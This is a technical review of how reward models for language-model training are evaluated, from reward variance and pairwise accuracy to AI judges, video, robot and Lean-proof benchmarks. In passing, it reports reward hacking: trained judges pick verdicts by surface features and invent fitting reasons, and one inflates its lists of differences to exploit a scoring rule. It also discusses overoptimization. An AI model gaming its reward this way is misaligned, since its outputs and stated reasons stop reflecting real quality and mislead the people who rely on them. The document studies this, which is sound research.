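### What the proof does not cover

The bound describes how training time grows as variance shrinks, but it is too loose to predict the length of a real run. It is divided by the square of the maximum answer length and by other factors. For answers of up to 1,000 tokens, these together come to at least 8 million, before accounting for how strongly the network's parameters affect its output. The strength of that effect can change during training and could, in theory, make up for low variance, although there was no sign of this in the experiments.

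The proof also assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, while real algorithms estimate the gradient from a sample of answers. It shows that low variance guarantees slow training, but not that high variance makes training fast or leads to better answers.

### A perfect ranking and a slow teacher

Razin and colleagues use this bound to show that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy more slowly than a very inaccurate one. For any starting policy of the simple kind described above, they construct one of each. The first ranks all the answers correctly, but its scores for the answers the policy is likely to give differ so little that training can take arbitrarily long to achieve a given improvement. The second gives one good answer a high score and ranks all the others backwards. With 1,000 possible answers, its accuracy is at most 0.2%, yet the policy quickly learns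 to give the good answer.

The second reward model works because training needs only one good answer as a target, and the time required depends on how often the policy already gives that answer. It would be useless for training any other behavior. The full theorem covers almost any two levels of accuracy. At nearly every level, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly, so the theorem does not imply that accurate reward models are bad for training.

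Reward variance also depends on the policy. Suppose a prompt has two excellent answers, one a formal proof and the other a worked example. Reward model F gives the proof a high score and everything else the same low score, and reward model E does the same for the worked example. A policy that often writes proofs and almost never writes worked examples will learn quickly from F and hardly at all from E. The reverse is true for a policy that often writes worked examples and almost never writes proofs. Razin and colleagues proved that this reversal can happen even when both policies start with the same average gold reward. A single leaderboard ranking therefore cannot show which reward model suits a particular policy.

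### Seven rewards for one policy

Razin and colleagues tested these ideas on the open language model Pythia-2.8B. They used the reward model ArmoRM as the gold reward and trained five reward models on its preferences. These five differed in how many of their training prompts had on-policy answers instead of answers from other language models.

A sixth reward model was the gold reward with its scores squeezed closer together but kept in the same order. All the rewards were then put on a common scale, and each was used to train the policy with RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO.

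| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy training data | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold order, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
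| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Although the squeezed reward was perfectly accurate, training on it raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the learned reward models worked better than the gold reward. With longer training, though, gains levelled off sooner with the learned reward models than with the gold reward, and training on the learned models sometimes lowered the gold reward.

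After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the increase in gold reward across the six reward models. Accuracy had a correlation of −0.28 when measured on the policy's answers and −0.51 when measured on other models' answers. A simple average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

These correlations depend heavily on the squeezed reward, which nobody would build for practical use. The five ordinary reward models rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's answers, so this experiment cannot show which of the two mattered. The reward model with the highest accuracy on other models' answers (76.2%) had the lowest accuracy on the policy's own. Razin and colleagues report that reward models of this kind trained policies poorly and tended to cause overoptimization. For ordinary reward models, the choice of test answers may therefore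 be a more serious problem than accuracy's failure to measure score gaps.

A second experiment used four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, to train several policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. The best reward model differed from policy to policy, as the theory predicted. The lowest-scoring model on RewardBench, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training with it raised its own scores the most. But it was inaccurate, and the gold reward did not rise accordingly. High variance helps a policy change quickly, but the reward model must also rank outputs accurately enough for those changes to improve the gold reward.

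### Why rescaling is only a partial remedy

Multiplying all the scores by 10 widens small gaps but also multiplies reward variance by 100, so variances are comparable only if the scores are on the same scale. Razin and colleagues therefore normalized their reward models before comparing them and limited all scores in their theorems to the range from −1 to 1.

Multiplying all the scores by a constant cannot help much if they are far apart only on answers the policy almost never gives. It also amplifies noise. The training algorithm estimates the gradient from a limited sample of answers, and when the true gradient is tiny, most of the estimate may be sampling error. In preliminary experiments, rescaling did not change the trends Razin and colleagues found.

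Some algorithms rescale the scores for each prompt separately. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), another relative of PPO, draws several answers to a prompt, subtracts the average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the scores' standard deviation. For the earlier reward model R, scores of 0.004, 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001 become 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 become the same numbers, so the small size of R's gaps would no longer matter.

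That works if the tiny gaps are accurate. If they are mostly noise, GRPO enlarges the noise too. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things being equal, the minimum noise in GRPO's updates, measured as mean squared error, is inversely proportional to reward variance, so if a prompt's reward variance is 100 times lower, the minimum is 100 times higher.

Experiments support both sides. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) found that dividing by the standard deviation helped on two sets of mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers. The benefit was largest in the middle of training, particularly on harder problems. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) used a Bradley-Terry reward model instead and found that the policy's answers were better and more varied without the division. Whether to enlarge small reward gaps therefore depends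 on how accurately the reward model ranks close pairs of the policy's own answers.

### Mistakes that speed up training

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), including several of the researchers who had worked on reward variance, extended this analysis in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They asked which reward model mistakes affect a policy during training, and found that some are harmless and a few are useful.

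A scoring mistake does little harm if the answer still scores below the policy's current average, because training generally makes such answers less likely anyway. A mistake also matters little if the policy almost never gives the answer and training is short enough that the answer stays rare. The one-in-10,000 answer in the earlier example became common only under heavy optimization.

A reward model's useful mistakes involve mediocre answers. Suppose a policy gives an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 90% of the time and a bad one 9% of the time, with gold rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is 0.64. By the formula for the simplest policies, training on the gold reward pushes the excellent answer up by 0.01 × 0.36 = 0.0036 and the mediocre one by 0.9 × 0.16 = 0.144. The mediocre answer is pushed up 40 times as much, so the excellent answer becomes rarer at first.

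Suppose a reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, the same as the bad one. The average score drops to −0.98, and only the excellent answer is above it. Training therefore makes the excellent answer more likely and the other two less likely. This reward model gets one of the three pairs wrong, but it leads the policy to the best answer more directly than the gold reward does. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the excellent answer is rare enough at the start.

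The example also shows a gap in the theory of reward variance. At the start, reward variance is about 0.27 under the gold reward and 0.04 under the mistaken one, so a developer who chose by initial variance would pick the gold reward, even though the policy learns more slowly under it. Variance under the gold reward drops sharply later, when the policy gives the mediocre answer nearly every time.

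The benefit depends on how the network represents the answers. If it represents the mediocre and excellent answers similarly, learning to give the mediocre one may help the policy learn the excellent one, so penalising the mediocre answer could do harm.

Shang and colleagues used these results to revise the accuracy score. Their version does not count a mistake if every rejected answer scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and compared both scores with the increase in gold reward. The revised score usually predicted the increase better, but its correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Accuracy measured on the training prompts predicted the increase much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2.

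### Comparing only good reward models

A weak correlation can also arise when accuracy matters just as much as ever. Height is a useful predictor of success at basketball in the general population but a much poorer one among professionals, who are nearly all tall. Statisticians call this range restriction. If the relationship is a straight line and the scatter around it is the same everywhere, a correlation of c in a wide group becomes

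c × u / √(1 − c² + c²u²)

in a narrower one, where u is the standard deviation of accuracy in the narrow group divided by that in the wide group. Suppose accuracy has a correlation of 0.8 with policy quality among reward models whose accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 points. Among leading models with a standard deviation of 2 points, the correlation is only 0.32. One extra point of accuracy improves the policy by the same amount in both groups, but in the narrow group other influences account for most of the variation.

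Noisy measurement lowers the correlation further. With 2,000 test pairs, an accuracy of about 75% has a standard error of roughly 1 percentage point. This error barely changes the correlation in the wide group, but lowers it from 0.32 to 0.28 in the narrow group.

The policies' results are also noisy, so a developer could easily miss the benefit of a more accurate reward model. By the normal-distribution calculation, reward models with accuracies of 73% and 76% achieve 0.66 and 0.73 of the possible gain. If perfect rewards would raise a policy's benchmark average by 6 points, these two would raise it by 4.0 and 4.4 points. That 0.4-point difference is half the 0.8-point difference Malik and colleagues saw between policies whose reward models had been trained in the same way.

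*R-Align* (2026) gives a possible example. It examined reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. On one benchmark, their accuracies all fell between 73% and 76% and had a correlation of 0.37 with the trained policies' performance. A second score, which also takes the reasons into account, had a correlation of 0.95 with the same results, so the policies did differ in a predictable way. Range restriction may explain why accuracy was the weaker predictor, but the reasons may also matter in a way that accuracy doesn't measure.

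Because of range restriction, accuracy may still matter even when it correlates weakly with policy quality among leading reward models. A strong correlation across a pool that includes terrible models also does not show that accuracy can identify the best one. In Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, the correlation was strongly positive across all 17 reward models but slightly negative among the nine strong, matched ones. Range restriction alone can weaken a positive correlation but cannot make it negative, so chance or some other influence must explain the negative result.

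### What accuracy guarantees for best-of-n

Several of these problems are much less serious for best-of-n sampling. Score gaps don't matter there, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. For imperfect reward models, Sriraman and Block's win-rate guarantee shows how much accuracy is needed.

Let ε be the pairwise error on the policy's own answers, which is one minus the accuracy when there are no ties. Compare best-of-n with any other policy that a developer might wish to match. Sriraman and Block prove that the win rate lost is at most a constant times

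n ε log(1/ε) + E.

E measures how hard it is to match the other policy by sampling from the starting policy. It is the total amount by which the other policy's answer probabilities exceed n / log(1/ε) times the starting policy's. A larger n makes E smaller, because best-of-n has more chances to find rare good answers.

The first term is the loss in quality from the reward model's mistakes. Best-of-n makes any answer at most n times as likely as before, so it makes the reward model's mistakes at most about n times as common. This cap protects best-of-n from the failure that Fluri and colleagues describe, in which a policy moves entirely into a region with almost no data. But the term grows with n, so overoptimization remains possible.

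They also prove a lower bound. Any method that selects from a sample of the policy's answers will, in some cases, lose nearly as much as the upper bound allows for best-of-n with a well-chosen n. No such method can therefore offer a much better guarantee from pairwise accuracy alone.

A small change to best-of-n removes the decline at large n. The developer picks an answer at random from a fixed top share of the sample, such as the best 100 of 1,600, instead of taking the highest-scoring one. Extra samples then make the cut-off more precise without shifting the selection toward the extreme scores, where mistakes are concentrated.

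The theorem is a strong argument for using accuracy to choose a reward model for best-of-n, but it is of little use for reward models as accurate as today's. With n = 16, the first term of the bound is 0.11 at an error of 0.1% and 5.5 at an error of 25%. Since no win rate can fall by more than 1, the bound guarantees nothing at the higher error. The five ordinary reward models in Razin and colleagues' experiment had errors of 34% to 41% on the policy's own answers. Best-of-n often works well with reward models like these, but the theorem does not explain why.

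## 2024 to 2026: the same test for AI judges, robots, video and proofs

Most of the reward models described so far read one answer and output a score. From 2024, developers also built reward models that read two answers, write out an assessment and name a winner. Pairwise accuracy was designed for models that output scores, but it requires only a winner, so it also works for the newer models that never produce a score. Developers also began to use it as a training target. Researchers working on video, robots and formal proofs built pairwise tests of their own.

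### Training a judge to pick the right answer

A generative reward model is a language model that writes a critique or a list of criteria before it gives a verdict. Examples include DeepSeek-GRM, RM-R1 and J1. The model may write a different critique each time, so some developers, including DeepSeek, collect several judgments and take a majority vote.

Reward models that write out their reasons are not always more accurate than those that only output a score. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists results on RM-Bench, the benchmark that separates content from style. Among models that write reasons, RM-R1 got 83.9% with 32 billion parameters and J1 got 82.7% with 70 billion. A Skywork reward model that only outputs a score got 92.8% with 8 billion.

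When developers train a judge by reinforcement learning, the judge is the policy. It writes several judgments of each pair, and each judgment earns a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. The average reward is therefore the judge's pairwise accuracy on the training pairs.

Suppose six of a judge's eight verdicts on a pair are right. GRPO, which compares each reward with the group's average, gives each right verdict an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. A right verdict gets the same advantage whether its reasons are sound or invented. If all eight verdicts are right, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from that pair.

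### Right verdicts on the wrong grounds

Two papers from November 2026, by overlapping teams, measured how this kind of training affects the reasons a judge gives. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a judge called STEP-GRM, which lists criteria, compares the answers on each one and then picks a winner. RightDiff, the judge that Chen and colleagues trained partly on Skywork's data, starts by listing the differences between the two answers. The researchers tested both judges on pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explained their preferences.

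| Training | STEP-GRM: correct verdicts | STEP-GRM: correct judgments on single criteria | RightDiff: correct verdicts | RightDiff: correct verdicts without the right evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.8% | 58.6% | 74.5% | 10.8% |
| Then rewards for correct verdicts | 74.9% | 54.3% | 75.1% | 22.5% |
| Then rewards for verdicts and reasons | 76.7% | 65.8% | 77.7% | 4.6% |

Rewarding only the verdict made both judges slightly more accurate but made their reasons worse. The judges probably learned to pick winners by surface features, such as length, and then wrote reasons to fit. Language models converted the human comments into the reference reasons, so the measures of the judges' reasons depend partly on those models.

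The usual benchmarks would not have reliably revealed the problem. Training on verdicts alone raised the score of a small STEP-GRM judge from 83.1 to 83.5 on RewardBench and from 72.1 to 73.2 on RM-Bench. It raised the RightDiff judge's score from 84.2 to 85.4 on RewardBench but lowered it from 73.5 to 71.8 on RM-Bench.

The two teams chose different remedies. For STEP-GRM, the researchers give the judge extra reward for agreeing with a separate model, which judges the answers on one criterion at a time without seeing the final verdict. For RightDiff, the researchers multiply the reward for a correct verdict by a score for how well the listed differences match the reference evidence. A judge can exploit that score too. When the researchers removed the limit on how many differences could count, the average list grew from 3.3 items to 8.1.

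### Policies trained with the new judges

Both teams also used their judges to choose pairs for training a policy with DPO, starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model from Alibaba. The last column below shows the average of three win rates from two chatbot tests, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. Before this training, the model averaged 40.3.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Trained policy |
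|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 90.4 | 67.7 | 42.2 |
| RubricRM | 82.7 | 70.0 | 47.1 |
| STEP-GRM, 4 billion parameters | 85.3 | 74.0 | 46.9 |
| RightDiff, 4 billion | 84.8 | 74.1 | 47.1 |
| RightDiff, 8 billion | 86.1 | 76.1 | 48.7 |
| STEP-GRM, 8 billion | 87.2 | 75.7 | 48.8 |

ArmoRM, an ordinary reward model from 2024, has the highest RewardBench score of the six reward models, but training with it produced the worst policy. It ranks last on RM-Bench, which matches the training result. However, four of the six models come from the same researchers, and each model was used to train only one policy. Neither team trained a policy with a judge that had learned from verdicts alone, so these experiments do not show how much a judge's unsound reasons harm a policy.

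DPO needs only a preferred and a rejected answer, which a judge can supply directly, but PPO needs a numerical reward. In *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) get this reward from a judge that answers "yes" or "no" without writing reasons. The judge compares the policy's new answer with a fixed reference answer to the same prompt, once in each presentation order. The reward is the average of the two probabilities it gives to the new answer being better. If the probability is 0.8 in one order and 0.6 in the other, the reward is 0.7. An answer identical to the reference always gets 0.5.

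This reward stays between 0 and 1, so an answer that already easily beats the reference has little more to gain. Xu and colleagues chose the reference by sampling several answers from the starting policy and picking one with an ordinary reward model. Policies improved as the reference went from a single random answer to the best of 30, then got slightly worse at the best of 40 and 50. The researchers think the reward model's choices became less trustworthy at that point, another case of overoptimization.

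On RewardBench, the judge was about as accurate as an ordinary reward model. It did better on the company's own test pairs, scoring 69.5% against 65.8% on familiar kinds of prompts. The 70-billion-parameter policy trained with the pairwise method averaged 52.3 on internal tests, compared with 50.9 for ordinary PPO, and won on six of eight public tests. The RewardBench scores did not predict this advantage. But both the training method and the reward model had changed, so either could be responsible.

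### Turning a rubric into a verdict

Jia and colleagues, at Alibaba, use an ordinary language model as the judge and leave it untrained. They put their effort into a written guide that tells the model how to draw up a rubric. For each pair of answers, the model lists the important differences, writes criteria with weights, and compares the answers on each criterion on a scale from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better). A program then combines the results:

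score = sum of (weight × comparison) / sum of weights.

Suppose accuracy has a weight of 3 and favours answer A by 1, completeness has a weight of 2 and favours B by 1, and tone has a weight of 1 and favours A by 2. The score is (3 − 2 + 2)/6 = 0.5, so A wins.

The model then judges the pair again with the answers swapped. If the two verdicts conflict, the system records a tie. In RewardBench 2, where each right answer is compared with several wrong ones, the result is a win if the right answer beats all of them, a loss if it loses to any, and a tie otherwise.

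These choices affect the scores. The same language model averaged 89.4% over four benchmarks when it compared the answers directly and 86.1% when it scored each answer separately. Jia and colleagues trained another language model to edit the judge's guide, using the judge's pairwise accuracy on about 2,000 labelled pairs as the reward for each edit. The edited guide raised the RewardBench 2 score from 85.4 to 90.7.

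How ties are counted may matter even more. With a small language model as judge, the system scored 92.4% on RM-Bench and tied on 15.1% of comparisons. These add up to more than 100%, so ties cannot all have counted as errors. If each tie had counted as half a point, the system would have made almost no wrong verdicts, so the score probably excludes ties.

If the system's accuracy leaves out ties, it isn't directly comparable with that of ordinary reward models, which rarely tie. The best-scoring version of the system got 93.0% on RM-Bench, just ahead of Skywork's 92.8%, but it tied on 7.4% of comparisons. Counting those ties as errors would lower its score to about 86%, and giving half a point for each would lower it to about 90%, so Skywork would be ahead under either rule.

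Jia and colleagues also trained the same 235-billion-parameter policy with three kinds of reward and averaged each version's scores over five public tests. The average was 68.4 with an ordinary reward model, 69.4 with rubric scores for single answers, and 71.3 with pairwise rubric verdicts. To save computation, the system compares each new answer with one randomly chosen answer from the same group instead of with every other answer, so a group of eight needs seven comparisons instead of 28. Judging still took 45% of the training time and ran on 128 GPUs.

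During training, the share of ties rose from about 30% to 45%, far above the rates on the benchmarks. Answers from the same policy are more alike than the answers in a benchmark pair, so even a judge with a high benchmark score often could not tell which was better.

### Video: ties and the names of the generators

The treatment of ties also changes rankings in video. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,000 pairs, each made up of an AI-generated video and a copy made worse in one specific way. For example, one copy might play six segments of the video in shuffled order, while another might freeze some frames so that the motion stutters. No one has to label the pairs, because the original is the better video by design. On a sample of pairs, people agreed with the intended label 96.4% of the time.

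The table shows four of the nine video reward models in the test.

| Reward model | Ties | Accuracy, counting ties as errors | Accuracy, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 0% | 73.3% (1st) | 73.6% (1st) |
| PickScore | 0% | 69.7% (2nd) | 69.7% (5th) |
| VisionReward | 21% | 58.0% (7th) | 71.3% (2nd) |
| LiFT | 61% | 19.5% (9th) | 50.7% (9th) |

Ignoring ties, as published benchmarks usually do, moves VisionReward from seventh place to second. Counting each tie as half a point, the expected result of guessing, would put it sixth. LiFT often ties because its scores are coarse. It gave 40% of the videos a score of 0.9.

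The average also hides a weakness on shuffled videos. People chose the original over the shuffled version every time, while VideoReward, the best of the nine, did so only 60.8% of the time. Rankings on five existing benchmarks did not correlate significantly with performance on this task.

Li and colleagues suggest that the older benchmarks reward a shortcut, much as RewardBench's math pairs did. The pairs in those benchmarks usually come from different video generators, and some generators are better than others. A program given only the names of the two generators could predict 74% to 78% of the labels.

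The researchers then trained two reward models on pairs made by their method. IsoVRM-Q2 learned only from these pairs, while IsoVRM-VR started from VideoReward, which had learned from human preferences. The researchers trained a video generator with each of the two new models and with VideoReward, and asked people to compare the results.

| Reward model | VideoGen-RewardBench | GenAI-Bench | MJ-Bench-Video | VBench-2.0 | Trained generator's win rate |
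|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsoVRM-Q2 | 71.5% | 67.9% | 61.2% | 60.1% | 55.4% |
| IsoVRM-VR | 73.3% | 68.2% | 69.0% | 63.5% | 51.2% |
| VideoReward | 73.2% | 69.9% | 66.4% | 56.3% | 43.3% |

IsoVRM-Q2 had the lowest accuracy of the three reward models on three of the four benchmarks, yet it trained the generator that people liked best. Only VBench-2.0 ranked VideoReward last. Each generator appeared in only 480 comparisons, so IsoVRM-Q2's lead over IsoVRM-VR could be due to chance, but its lead over VideoReward is too large for that. The experiment shows that relying on those benchmarks can mislead, but three reward models are too few to estimate how often this happens.

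### Robots: one action, two descriptions

In robotics, developers use vision-language models, which take images and text as input, to score how well a robot has carried out an instruction. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon et al., 2026) tested whether the score depends on the instruction's wording. It used 2,390 recordings of real robots, each with a human-checked progress score from 1 to 5, and 21,673 paraphrases of the instructions. In one case, a model gave a robot 1 out of 5 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and 5 out of 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

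The main measure is the share of recordings that get both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing score (4 or 5) under different paraphrases. When the paraphrases described the goal instead of the action, or the reverse, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave both kinds of score to 60.7% of recordings, compared with 8.6% for RoboReward-4B, a much smaller model trained specifically to score robots. Larger models were not generally more consistent.

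The researchers then used 11 models to choose the best of 20 recordings. Regret was the difference in true progress between the best recording available and the one chosen. Models whose scores contradicted each other more often had higher regret, with a correlation of 0.88. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the same average scoring error, but Claude's scores contradicted each other much less often. Claude's regret was 0.58 and Gemini's was 1.33, while choosing at random gave 1.40.

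Jeung and colleagues also measured pairwise accuracy, which is how often each model gave the higher score to the recording with more progress. Across the same 11 models, accuracy has a correlation of −0.81 with regret in the best-of-20 test. With so few models, this is too close to the result for consistency to show that consistency is the better guide. Accurate models also tended to be consistent, so the two measures provide much of the same information.

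The test used existing recordings and did not train a robot, so it resembles best-of-n sampling and does not measure how reinforcement learning changes behaviour.

### Mathematics and code: when a program can check the answer

For some tasks, developers don't need a learned reward model. A program can compare the final answer to a math problem with the known solution, run tests on computer code, or check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Training on these results is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The reward is typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. It takes few resources to compute, and a policy cannot raise it by writing something that merely looks correct, although tests for code can miss bugs.

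A reliable checker has a pairwise accuracy of 100% on pairs with one right and one wrong answer. But if a problem is too hard for any attempt to succeed, every attempt gets a reward of 0. The reward variance is then zero, so the policy learns nothing, even if one attempt was a single step from success.

Learned reward models are still useful here because they could give credit for partial progress or help choose which attempt to pursue. Developers also still need them, or AI judges, for writing, advice and other tasks with no definite answer. Developers can combine the two kinds of reward. Jia and colleagues' system adds or subtracts a fixed amount for requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit, and uses the rubric to score the rest.

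Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026) built *FormalRewardBench* to compare reward models for formal proofs without having to train a policy with each one, the same reason Ai2's researchers gave for building RewardBench. The benchmark has 250 pairs, each with a Lean proof that passes the checker and an incorrect alternative. They made the incorrect proofs in five ways, including changing one detail of a correct proof, adding comments that defend a mistake, and replacing the proof with Python code.

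Models judged each pair of proofs in two ways. In the first, the model rated each proof separately. In the second, it compared the two directly and had to choose correctly in both presentation orders, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on both, with 70.1% on the first and 59.8% on the second. It had also helped produce the incorrect proofs, which may have affected its scores.

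Requiring a model to be right in both orders makes a large difference. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained to write Lean proofs, mostly chose whichever proof came first. It was right 94.9% of the time when the correct proof came first and 9.8% when it came second. The average is 52%, about the same as guessing, but it was right in both orders only 9.4% of the time.

An overall score can also hide how little a judge understands about proofs. CompassJudger-14B, a model trained to compare answers, was right on all the pairs with Python code, where it only had to notice the wrong language, but on just 2% of the pairs with long, elaborate but incorrect proofs.

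A learned reward model would be most useful if it could give credit for partial progress, which requires ranking two failed proofs by how close each came to succeeding. The benchmark does not test this ability, because every pair contains a correct proof, which Lean can already identify. Ulusan and colleagues did not train any policies, and they call it an open question whether better scores on their benchmark would lead to better results in training.
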